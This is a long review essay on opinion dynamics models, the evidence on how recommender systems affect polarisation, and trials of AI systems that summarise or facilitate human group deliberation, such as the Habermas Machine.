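A fairer test is to forecast opinions that were not used to choose the model's settings, and compare those forecasts with a forecast that nothing will change. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026) did this with the European Social Survey, which runs every two years. It tested the Deffuant-Weisbuch and Hegselmann-Krause models and two models with more psychological detail.

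They used six questions on which a country's answers had changed noticeably, such as trust in people in Hungary and attitudes to immigration in the UK. For each model, they chose the settings that best fitted the early surveys, then used each later survey to predict the next. A forecast scored 1 if it was perfect and 0 if it was no better than assuming no change.

Scores were close to 0, and no model consistently beat the no-change forecast. The fitting procedure mostly produced parameters that "freeze" the models, such as a confidence bound so near zero that nobody influences anybody. When Moor-Smith and Carpentras generated artificial data from the models, the same procedure recovered the dynamics of three of the four well, so it can detect those dynamics when they are present.

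One likely reason for the freezing is that the average opinion in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model never changes. No settings can make the model reproduce a general rise or fall in trust. The surveys also sample different people each time and don't record who talks to whom. The result is strong evidence against using these models to forecast national opinion, but weaker evidence about a small community whose members mostly influence one another.

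In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) forecast individual Twitter users' opinions, which they inferred from the sentiment of tweets about Covid and the 2020 US election. They used the first 70% of each period to set up the simulations and the rest to test them. Of four classical models, the Hegselmann-Krause model had the smallest average error, about 0.31 for both topics on a scale from −1 to 1. The Deffuant-Weisbuch model's errors were 0.45 and 0.41.

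These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Berjawi and colleagues chose the settings that worked best in the test period. The models' ranking also depends on the measure. For the Covid tweets, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people stay attached to their original opinions, matched the real spread of opinion and the similarity between connected users more closely than the Hegselmann-Krause model did.

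Berjawi and colleagues don't report a no-change forecast, but a Hegselmann-Krause model with a bound of 0 should be equivalent to one, since nobody's opinion changes. Its error on the election data was 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best bound, which suggests that the model predicts slightly better than assuming no change. However, the Deffuant-Weisbuch model with a bound of 0 should give the same forecast, and its listed error is 0.45. The gain could therefore come from a difference in how the team ran the models.

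Having a language model play each user gave much smaller errors, of 0.15 and 0.12. Hiding the opinions and posts of a user's contacts from the language model raised the errors to 0.26 and 0.20, still below those of every classical model. Removing the user's personal profile instead raised them to 0.38 and 0.30. A user's profile therefore seems to have predicted their later tweets better than their contacts' opinions and posts did.

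### What a good fit can mean

Models can match online data closely without forecasting anything. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) applied a voter model to Twitter accounts active before the 2017 French presidential election. In the model, official party accounts never changed their opinion, and each user repeatedly copied the opinions of accounts they had retweeted. The party a user supported most often in the model matched the user's declared party 92.5% of the time.

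Much of this accuracy comes from users' direct retweets of party accounts. Among the 73% of users who had directly retweeted a party account, picking the party they retweeted most was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the model. The model is more useful for the other 27%, for whom the published figures imply an accuracy of roughly 82%. But the retweets and party labels come from the same campaign, so the result shows that retweets reveal allegiance, not that people acquired it by copying others. People often mention opponents to attack them, and when Vendeville used mentions instead of retweets, the model correctly identified only 2% of the supporters of the far-right Front National.

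A snapshot of opinions does not show how they developed. Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022), in *The drivers of online polarization*, fitted three models to the distribution of opinions on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. Their own model, in which an algorithm selects like-minded contacts, reproduced extreme polarisation best. But they fitted each platform's starting opinions along with the other parameters, so the history before the snapshot comes from the model rather than from observation.

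Fewer studies follow users' opinions over time. In *D-MODD*, Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026) tracked Twitter users through the climate debate of 2022, placing them on a scale according to whom they retweeted. Users tended to drift back towards one of two camps, and those between the camps moved most erratically. A model with only this drift and random movement closely reproduced the changes from one period to the next. Since it has no rule for how users influence one another, a model can fit a divided community's history well without such a rule.

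The study also can't show whether the camps moved apart, because Achitouv and colleagues rescaled the positions in each period to keep known climate activists and climate deniers the same distance from each other.

Some evidence suggests that people's opinions move towards those of their contacts. *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020) describes data on 1.66 million users of the Russian network VKontakte, with opinions estimated at three points in time. In an earlier analysis of these data, users were more likely to shift in a given direction if their friends' average opinion lay in that direction. This is consistent with averaging, but the same pattern would appear if friends responded to the same news at different speeds.

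### Communities of people who use AI

Studies of AI users' communities have mostly described what members discuss and how they treat one another. Many concern forums about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. *Frictionless Love* (2026) identified seven such communities on Reddit and recorded their size and when they started. *Me and My Bot* (2026) classified 5,504 posts from forums such as those for the companion apps Replika and Nomi. Members discussed both their relationships with their own bots and the technology in general. Members of the same forum may therefore hold different beliefs about what these systems are.

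Hostility appears both to bring people into these communities and to separate them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied a Reddit community of people with AI partners. Among posts that mentioned how members had found it, the most common route was a link from another Reddit community, often in a hostile post. In effect, critics acted as recommenders by showing potential members where to find people like themselves. About a tenth of posts expressed a wish for community and belonging. Around 2% warned others about the risks of AI companions, so members disagreed at least somewhat.

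In interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people with AI companions described attacks on Reddit users who wanted to discuss what they saw as "emergent behaviour" in their companions. One reported response was "you're mentally ill, go touch grass". According to the study, such attacks separate people with different views of how AI behaves. This resembles the models in which disagreement breaks up groups. But the evidence comes from a few interviewees, and interviews can't show how many people left a forum or whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

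*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) connects companion forums to other Reddit communities according to how many users they share. This kind of network could help estimate how many communities people belong to. But by itself it doesn't show whether a shared user left one forum for the other or uses both.

None of these studies followed the same members' opinions over time, so they provide no evidence that opinions in AI-user communities diverged. Members who disagree now may have disagreed before they joined.

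Researchers could check this with existing records, since *Frictionless Love* drew its posts from Arctic Shift, an archive of Reddit's history. They could choose a question that divides members, such as whether companions show emergent behaviour, and track the views of people who move between forums. If people's views already matched the new forum before they arrived, the forums are sorting people by belief. If their views changed only afterwards, influence within the forum is a more plausible explanation.

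## Recommender systems that choose whom people meet

People in an online community have to meet before they can influence one another, and on large platforms a recommender usually brings them together. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of the content people consume.

Most recommenders predict how likely a user is to click on, like or watch each item, then show the items with the highest scores. One common method gives every user and item a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. To score an item, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adds the results. For a user with the numbers 0.9 and 0.2, a post with 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.74, but a post with 0.1 and 0.9 would score only 0.27. If people who liked the same posts tend to vote the same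 way, one of the numbers may come to track political leaning, even if the system is given no information about politics.

In the models' terms, ranking by predicted engagement raises homophily in whom people meet. Suggesting a group raises a user's hyperdegree (the number of groups they belong to) and changes how much their groups overlap. Showing a stranger's post creates contact without a tie, which may influence the reader but usually doesn't influence the author.

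A recommender system can change whom users meet without changing their confidence bounds. A user who ignores opinions more than 0.2 away from their own can keep doing so while the feed changes how many people within that distance they meet.

With one-way contact, the average opinion in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model is no longer constant. If 100 readers at 0.5 each see a post by an author at 0.6 and move halfway towards it, they end up at 0.55 while the author stays at 0.6. The average therefore moves towards the authors the recommender favours.

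### Ranking by similarity

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a recommender to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. The model picks an agent at random, then picks its partner with probability proportional to d^−γ, where d is the distance between their opinions. When γ is 0, all partners are equally likely. For an agent at 0.5, a partner at 0.55 is 6 times as likely as one at 0.8 when γ is 1, and about 18 times as likely when γ is 1.6. The two then compromise if their opinions are within the confidence bound, as in the original model.

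In simulations with 500 agents and a bound of 0.32, the agents reached consensus without the recommender but usually split into two camps when γ was 1.6. With a bound of 0.35, extra clusters began to appear at a γ of about 1.3, and with a bound of 0.2, the recommender increased the usual two clusters to three. The recommender did not change how tolerant the agents were. It made similar agents meet so often that they formed tight clusters before agents with intermediate opinions could link the clusters.

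Agreement also took much longer, because each meeting between similar agents removes only a little disagreement. With a bound of 0.4, the number of meetings per agent grew roughly as 35 × exp(γ^3.4), which is about 95 when γ is 1 and 4,900 when it is 1.6. Some of those meetings only reduced differences too small to notice, because Sîrbu and colleagues waited until no opinion changed by more than 0.00001. But the slowdown occurred even when the bound was 1 and agents ignored no one, so an observer could find a community still divided by its recommender even though the model predicts eventual consensus.

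Consensus was also harder to reach in these simulations when the initial opinions had a gap in the middle. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* added media sources to the model and started it from a real Twitter network, in which Italians were arguing about footballers taking the knee at Euro 2020. In this version, by contrast, algorithmic bias reduced polarisation.

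In voter-type models, the effect of filtering depends on how people copy. Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure on coexistence*, assume that a platform hides each contact who disagrees with the user with probability b. If a share x of a user's contacts disagree, the share among those still visible is

(1 − b)x / (1 − bx).

When b is 0.5, a user with four opponents among ten contacts would see about two opponents and six allies, so the share of opponents among the contacts they see would fall from 40% to about 25%.

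Suppose agents copy one visible contact at random, and 60% of a well-mixed population holds the opinion "yes". Without filtering, the split stays the same on average. With b at 0.5, a random agent switches from no to yes with probability 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.171, and from yes to no with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Filtering therefore makes proportional copying favour the majority, which gains agents faster than it loses them, and the population moves towards consensus.

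The same filter can keep two communities divided if they start with opposite majorities. Suppose the communities are equal in size and a tenth of each person's contacts are in the other community. If people change their minds only by copying, Peralta and colleagues' equations imply that the division is stable when the platform hides from people more than about 56% of the contacts who disagree with them. With 80% hidden, one community stays at 94% yes and the other at 6%. Below the 56% threshold, any slight overall lead grows until both communities hold the same opinion.

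Peralta and colleagues obtained the opposite result when people follow the majority of their visible contacts and occasionally change their minds at random. Two camps can then exist without any filtering, and strong filtering can break them up. If 90% of a dissenter's contacts disagree and the platform hides nine tenths of those opponents, only 47% of the contacts still visible disagree. The dissenter no longer sees an opposing majority and so has no reason to conform. Random changes of mind keep producing dissenters, and eventually both opinions are about equally common in each community, which Peralta and colleagues call coexistence. The normalised standard deviation can't distinguish coexistence from two separate camps, because any even split between two labels gives its maximum value.

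Models with repulsion also predict that filtering can reduce polarisation. Sîrbu and colleagues raise the possibility that, if meeting an opponent makes people more extreme, a recommender that keeps opponents apart prevents some of that shift. In the argument-exchange model of Mäs and Flache, the same recommender makes two camps more likely because people hear fewer opposing reasons. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites a similar conclusion by Mäs and Bischofberger, that whether personalisation polarises people depends largely on the opinion model.

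### Suggesting friends

Friend suggestions can sort people by opinion even when the platform has no data on their opinions. Many suggestions rely on shared contacts, and Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, found that this alone can produce networks prone to polarisation. Connecting friends of friends creates tight clusters, and each cluster can settle on its own opinion even if nobody tries to avoid disagreement. When some agents moved towards their opponents' opinions and others moved away, suggesting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions.

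Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, compare suggestions based on shared contacts with suggestions based on similar opinions. In their model, each step works as follows:

1. Every agent in turn receives one new contact. With probability ρ the recommender chooses by similarity of opinion, and otherwise by the number of shared contacts.
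2. The agent accepts and drops one existing contact at random.
3. All agents update their opinions together. An agent keeps 99% of its opinion x and adds a tenth of the average of tanh(0.3y) over its contacts, where y is a contact's opinion.

This version of the reinforcement model uses settings that make neutrality unstable, so if the recommender chooses contacts at random, the whole population ends near one extreme, at about 9.95 or −9.95.

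An exponent sets how strongly the recommender favours similarity. For an agent with opinion 5, a candidate with opinion 4 is ten times as likely to be suggested as one with opinion −5 if the exponent is 1, and a hundred times as likely if it is 2. When suggestions relied mainly on opinion, the outcome changed abruptly from radical consensus to two camps at an exponent of about 1. When they relied mainly on shared contacts, this change required a higher exponent, and the network broke into more pieces, with opinion leaning to one side overall.

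Recommending people by both similar opinions and shared contacts had one advantage over using either alone. When the recommender strongly favoured similar opinions, giving a little weight to shared contacts kept the network connected and allowed moderate opinions to survive. The mixture is appealing because it reduces division without creating the radical consensus that random suggestions produce in this model.

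But the model gives the recommender a lot of power. Users accept every suggestion, and someone with ten contacts could replace most of them within a few dozen steps. An opinion, by comparison, takes about 100 steps to lose 63% of its strength. In practice, networks may change far more slowly. In a later extension of Sîrbu and colleagues' model, letting agents replace ties made little difference to the final opinions when ties changed much more slowly than opinions.

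### Suggesting groups

Few models of recommenders contain true group interactions. In Sîrbu and colleagues' model, agents meet in pairs. Peralta and colleagues describe some of their rules as group interactions, but each agent responds jointly to its network contacts, who need not share a group. In the models by Santos and colleagues and by Dantas Franco and colleagues, the recommenders only suggest ties.

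The extension of Sîrbu and colleagues' model is an exception, because it also includes groups of three mutual friends. If two agree within the confidence bound and the third does not, all three adopt the average opinion of the two. This peer pressure made consensus more common and partly offset the effects of both low tolerance and filtering. The result follows from letting a majority override the third member's confidence bound, so it doesn't show that group discussion would help people who ignore distant opinions.

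To predict what suggesting groups would do, one has to combine the recommender with the group models. Suppose that half of a large population holds yes and half no, and that people discuss the question in groups of three. If members are chosen at random, the chance that both of the others oppose a given person is 25%. If the recommender instead gives each of them an 80% chance of agreeing with that person, it is 4%. The chance that a person has at least one such group depends on how many groups they belong to:

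| Groups per person | Members chosen at random | Members 80% likely to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 12% |
| 7 | 87% | 25% |
| 15 | 99% | 46% |

Someone in fifteen groups of people similar to them is less likely to face unanimous opposition than someone in three randomly formed groups. If people switch opinions only when everyone else in a group disagrees with them, a platform could suggest five times as many groups and still leave more people with no chance of changing their minds.

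The same problem arises in the reinforcement model. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues found that sparse groups favoured polarisation and dense groups favoured radical consensus, but they did not select groups for similarity. A recommender could keep the two camps apart if it raised hyperdegree by suggesting like-minded groups, or if it formed groups from existing friends.

In bounded confidence models, the variance rule supports placing a lone dissenter in a large group that otherwise agrees, while the range rule supports leaving that person out.

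Suggestions also make it easier to leave a group, because a member who falls out with it no longer has to search for a better one. This might correspond to a higher rate of leaving in the adaptive models. Golovin and colleagues found that even a low rate was enough to split communities that follow majorities.

### Posts from outside

Suppose that a reader's four contacts all agree with them, and the platform adds one opposing post, which the reader treats as a fifth contact. The models predict:

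| Model | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | None, if the post is beyond the bound |
| Proportional copying | Switches with probability 0.2 |
| Squared rule | Switches with probability 0.04 |
| Switching only if all others disagree | None |
| Reinforcement, with equal attention to all | Conviction falls from 20 to 12 |
| Argument exchange | Moves towards the post if its argument is new |
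| Repulsion | Moves away from the post |

In the reinforcement example, everyone is at 20 or −20. The opposing post cancels one ally's influence, leaving three fifths of the original total. A reader who pays much more attention to similar people would barely move.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, model a platform where users see only recommended content and never meet one another. Opinions and content range from −1 to 1. The recommender scores each stance by how often the user has liked it, how long they watched it and how popular it is with everyone, then usually shows a high-scoring one. The user watches a share w of the video, and their opinion becomes

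0.9 × [w × (stance of the video) + (1 − w) × (current opinion)] + 0.1 × (original opinion).

People watch more of a video when it is on their side, particularly if both they and the video are extreme. A user whose opinion starts at 0.4 would watch 83% of a video at 0.8 and move to 0.70. The same user would watch 17% of a video at −0.8 and move to 0.22, a smaller shift towards the video's position.

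Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 steps. When opinions started close to neutral, a recommender that concentrated on the highest-scoring content made users more extreme and more divided. With only two stances available, at −1 and 1, the population split between them. With three, the neutral stance usually went viral, and opinions gathered around it. With eleven or more, most users found content close to their own views and changed little.

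The model also predicts less polarisation when popularity counts for more than half of the score. In its equation, users who see only neutral videos keep about 18% of their original distance from neutral, so someone who started at 0.4 ends at 0.07. But the starting opinions were balanced around neutral, which helps neutral content become popular. In a community that already leaned one way, the viral video would probably lean that way too and move everyone towards its position. A recommender that promotes popular content could then bring users into agreement without making their opinions more moderate.

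Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, found that the effects of filtering depend on how clustered people's contacts are, but that moderately favouring one opinion in users' feeds could quickly make it dominant.

More recent work uses friends' opinions to choose which outside posts to show a user. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, model how users, creators and a recommender respond to one another. Their recommender selects content close to the average opinion of the user and everyone who can influence them within d steps in the network, whereas an ordinary recommender selects content close to the user's own opinion. If a user with opinion 0.8 is directly influenced by three people with opinions 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the target for d = 1 is 0.4.

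In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, opinions formed distinct clusters when d was 0. Setting d to 6 reduced the clustering but left users much less satisfied, and setting it to 3 was a good compromise. A comparison of d = 0 and d = 3 on a Facebook network of 4,039 users, with invented opinions, suggests the approach can also work on a real friendship network.

Satisfaction here means only that content is close to the user's opinion, so showing more distant content reduces satisfaction by definition. The approach also requires some disagreement in friends' networks, because in an isolated like-minded community, the average opinion within any number of steps of a user is the one everybody already holds. The recommender averages over several people, but those people never discuss anything as a group.

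### Exposure, opinions and hostility

Most of these models assume that changing what people see will eventually change what they think. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders, found more evidence about what people see than about whether it changes their attitudes.

Even the effect on exposure can be modest. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports that, for 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified posts by far-left friends by about 22% (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%). It seemed to reduce exposure to posts by right-leaning friends by 11%, but that estimate was compatible with no reduction. This supports treating ranking as a source of homophily, though a weaker one than the strong filtering in the models.

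The largest field experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the US election of November 2020. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, including those who kept the ranked feed. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers detected no change in polarisation over issues or in hostility towards the other party.

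In another of these experiments, also published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested homophily more directly. They reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,000 Facebook users. The share of content from such sources fell from 54% to 36%, while the share from sources on the other political side rose only from 21% to 28%. Again, neither opinions nor hostility changed detectably. This result is hard to reconcile with models in which feeds change opinions quickly. In Davidson and Ye's main simulations, a single video can shift someone's opinion by 0.3 on a scale 2 units wide.

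The experiments had limitations. Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranked feed was not the usual one. Much of what people see on Facebook is also unrelated to politics. Changing the feed can alter how much people see as well as what they see, and the two effects are easy to confuse. In simulations with language-model agents, *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) found that recommendation raised polarisation, but by less when agents saw equal numbers of posts.

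Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced recommendations or ones slanted towards a particular view. The recommendations influenced what people watched, but the experiments produced little evidence that a short period of slanted viewing polarised their opinions on policy.

Results from X are more mixed. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made some political opinions more conservative, including views on the war in Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but did not significantly change hostility towards the other party. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

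According to a study published in 2026, a ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. This fits models in which ties and opinions change together. Recommendations can therefore create lasting ties, so removing the recommender doesn't restore the old network. However, opinions shifted in one direction, which looks more like the effect of a feed that favours one side than like two groups moving apart.

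Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more of them made people colder by a similar amount.

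Hostility between political groups can change without a change in their opinions. Ro'ee Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile towards the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. Models with a single opinion scale can't represent this result, because in them two sides can only become closer if their opinions do.

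### From one user's feed to a population

Field experiments change the feeds of individuals while leaving most of their contacts' feeds unchanged. The models predict what happens when everyone's feed changes, and the two effects can differ greatly in size.

In the two communities in Peralta and colleagues' model, with 80% of opposing contacts hidden, 94% of each community holds its local majority opinion. An experiment that removed the filter for one user would expose that user to all their contacts, about 85% of whom hold the local majority opinion. If the user copies contacts at random, they would then hold that opinion about 85% of the time instead of 94%, an effect of nine percentage points.

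If the platform removes the filter for everybody, each person's contacts start to change their minds too. After ten updates per person, the local majority falls to about 56%. Eventually both communities have the same balance of opinion, so the two camps disappear. The corresponding effect on an individual is nine points, which a small experiment might not detect.

The reverse error is also possible, because gains from a short trial may fade once people get used to a new feed or creators learn to write for it. And if the ties a recommender created remain after it is removed, as on X, an experiment that turns it off can't measure the effect of first turning it on.

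The null results from 2020 are therefore good evidence that changing some people's feeds, while everyone else's stay the same, does not quickly cause large changes in their opinions. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of ranking everyone's feed for ten years. To test the models' predictions, researchers would have to randomise whole communities that have few ties to one another, change the feed for every member of the treated communities, and track opinions, hostility and ties separately for long enough to see whether people change whom they follow.

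Group recommendations would be well suited to such a test, but the published field experiments have mostly changed posts or individual ties. According to a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2020, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. This suggests that recommendations can have a large effect on hyperdegree, but it doesn't show whether the people who joined already held extreme views, or what they would have joined otherwise. Facebook stopped recommending political groups shortly before the 2020 election, so that year's experiments reveal little about the effects of such recommendations.

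Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for about 20 million users over five years. They studied whether people found new jobs, but a similar experiment could vary suggested groups and measure opinions. The platform would suggest groups of strangers to some users and groups of existing contacts to others, keeping the number of groups and the mix of opinions the same. If overlap matters as the reinforcement model predicts, opinions should stay further apart among people whose new groups contain only people they already know.

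## AI facilitators and participants in human discussion

Recommenders affect which people meet. AI systems can also take part in the discussions that follow, in at least four roles that change different parts of a group model.

| Role | What the AI does | What changes in a group model |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Writes a statement of what the group thinks | Members react to a shared text as well as, or instead of, one another |
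| Facilitator | Asks questions and prompts quiet members to speak | Different members and arguments get attention, but the group gains no new opinion |
| Member | Argues for a position | The group gains an agent, which changes its average, its spread and its majority |
| Private adviser | Talks to one person outside the group | That person's hyperdegree rises by one, because they gain a group of two |

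In practice the roles overlap. A summary that favours one side, for example, works much like an extra member on that side.

### Two illustrations

The following calculations are illustrations, not findings. They assume that people give an AI's opinion the same weight as a person's.

An AI member with an opinion of 0.5 could mediate between two people at 0 and 1. With a bound of 0.3, the group can then agree under the variance rule but not under the range rule. If the AI instead sided with the person at 0, the variance would be 0.33, just above the bound.

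An AI is easy to copy, unlike a human mediator. With k copies at 0.5, the variance is 0.5/(k + 1), so 25 copies would bring these two opponents to agreement even with a bound of 0.02. The variance rule implies that a platform could settle any argument by adding enough moderate accounts, which is a good reason to doubt the rule when the extra members are AI systems.

The table shows the average opinion that a user at +1 and a person at −0.8 each face when they share a group in the reinforcement model.

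| | No AI | Neutral AI at 0 | AI that mirrors the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faced by the user | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Faced by the other person | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |

With the neutral AI, the group still opposes the user on balance and counts as cross-cutting, but with the mirroring AI it does neither, even though the other person still disagrees with the user. The mirroring AI reduces opposition for the user but not for the other person, who faces as much as they would without any AI.

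But a neutral AI doesn't necessarily make people moderate. If these two people had no other groups and total influence was 20, both would end near +20 in all three cases, because the user's initial leaning is slightly stronger. The AI's position matters more when the user's other groups are friendly, because this group may be the only one pulling the user the other way.

Evidence is mixed on the assumption that people give AI and human opinions equal weight. Earlier experiments cited in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people conform less to robots and virtual avatars than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but conform more to robots in uncertain tasks such as judging emotions.

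### The Habermas Machine

The best-known early experiment tested a summariser. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Their participants, usually in groups of five, never spoke to one another directly. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure was:

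1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects statements by simulating an election.
3. Members rate and rank the selected statements, then privately criticise the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in response, and members rank the new versions.

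The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online research platform. Before and after the discussions, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on each question. Tessler and colleagues calculated each group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on the two sides. In a group of five with no neutral members, a split of three to two scores 20 and four to one scores 60.

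Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides adds 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one net change of side for every five group discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

This is direct evidence that division within groups fell, but a moderate consensus gets the same score as a radical one. Five people who somewhat agree score 100, and so do five who strongly agree.

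Tessler and colleagues also recruited 372 people who read and rated one another's written opinions without any mediation. Agreement in these groups did not change. The result is awkward for the argument-exchange model, which predicts that people who read opponents' reasons will move towards them. Something about working on a joint statement may matter more than hearing the other side. It need not be the AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups preferred a statement written by a human mediator. (Groups preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time, but these mediators were not professionals.)

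Initial majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, more often than minorities, which grew in 20% to 26%. Proportional copying predicts no average gain for either side, so this is weak evidence for a rule that favours majorities. The revised statements can't easily explain the majorities' gains, because they gave minority opinions a weight of 36% when minorities made up only 29% of members on average.

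More agreement within groups could still divide a population if different groups united on opposite sides. Some evidence on this comes from the study's replication, a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. But everyone in the assembly used the machine, so we can't tell how far the same people would have shifted after thinking about the questions on their own.

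### Criticisms and successors

Several critics object to the aim of the system. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus conflicts with Habermas's own theory, which does not treat consensus as the goal that should structure deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and method of combining preferences builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

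The method of combining preferences is also the part of the system that most resembles the group models. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, describes an earlier version that compared methods, including one that gave every member's preferences equal weight and one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. The variance and range rules differ in much the same way, since moderates can offset an extreme member under the variance rule, but an extreme member has a veto under the range rule. A designer can therefore choose which kind of rule to use for the statement, but people may still apply a different one when they decide whether to change their minds.

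Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that participants in private mediation may miss the chance to build relationships. The private format also limits what we can learn about homophily from their experiment, because people who never meet can't form or break ties.

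People may avoid discussions mediated by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants were less willing to join deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If a community of AI users held an AI-facilitated discussion about AI, the facilitation could deter the sceptical side from joining.

Successors to the Habermas Machine have changed the role of the AI. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that the Habermas Machine still requires participants to read, write and come back. *Agora* (2026) has people practise with AI personas to learn how to find consensus in discussions with humans.

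### Facilitators in live discussions

Three trials published in 2026 put AI facilitators into live text chats. Two used *hidden profile* tasks, in which each member knows only some of the relevant facts and the group must combine them to identify the best option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), groups had to choose a city to host a sporting event. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), they had to choose the best job candidate. In the third trial, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups discussed how to divide real donations between charities.

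| Trial | Groups | Main outcome | Result with AI facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | 281 groups of five | Facts shared | 2.9 more facts, out of 30, than without facilitation |
| Córdova and colleagues | 138 groups of three | Correct unanimous decisions | 56.5%, compared with 32.6% without facilitation |
| Parisi and colleagues | 293 groups of three | Change in agreement about the donations | No significant gain |

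Only Parisi and colleagues used the change in agreement as their main outcome, and their groups discussed charities rather than a divisive political issue. The other two trials mainly measured information sharing and decision quality. Córdova and colleagues also found that groups with AI facilitation were more likely to vote unanimously, but their task had a right answer, and members earned a bonus if they all chose it.

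In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, the AI mostly helped by drawing out quiet members. Everyone contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with an AI facilitator and 39% of groups without facilitation. Yet the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city less often than the unfacilitated ones (23% compared with 31%), though the difference could be due to chance. Facts about the city members initially favoured were almost twice as strongly associated with the final choice as facts about the best city. People can apparently hear new arguments and give them little weight, whereas in the argument-exchange model every new argument has equal weight.

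Córdova and colleagues used an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It messaged either the whole group or each member privately. Both versions led to correct decisions in 26 of 46 groups, but only messaging the whole group significantly increased how many privately held facts about the best candidate members revealed.

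The two trials may have produced different results partly because their groups started from different positions. Alsobay and colleagues gave every member information that favoured the same wrong city, so their groups began like-minded. Córdova and colleagues gave each member information that favoured a different candidate, so theirs began divided. A facilitator may more easily help a group that already disagrees than one that agrees on the wrong answer. But the trials also differed in group size, AI model and style of facilitation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

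In the study by Parisi and colleagues, agreement had little room to improve. Groups knew that more agreement would give them more say over the real donations, and their median agreement after discussion was already 91 out of 100 in the first round.

The facilitators did affect how groups allocated the money. Compared with groups without a facilitator, groups allocated 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women when the AI followed a set of principles for intervening, and 3.8 points less when it mainly summarised. Transcripts suggest that the AI sometimes repeated one member's unusual proposal, making that proposal a reference point for the whole group. Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

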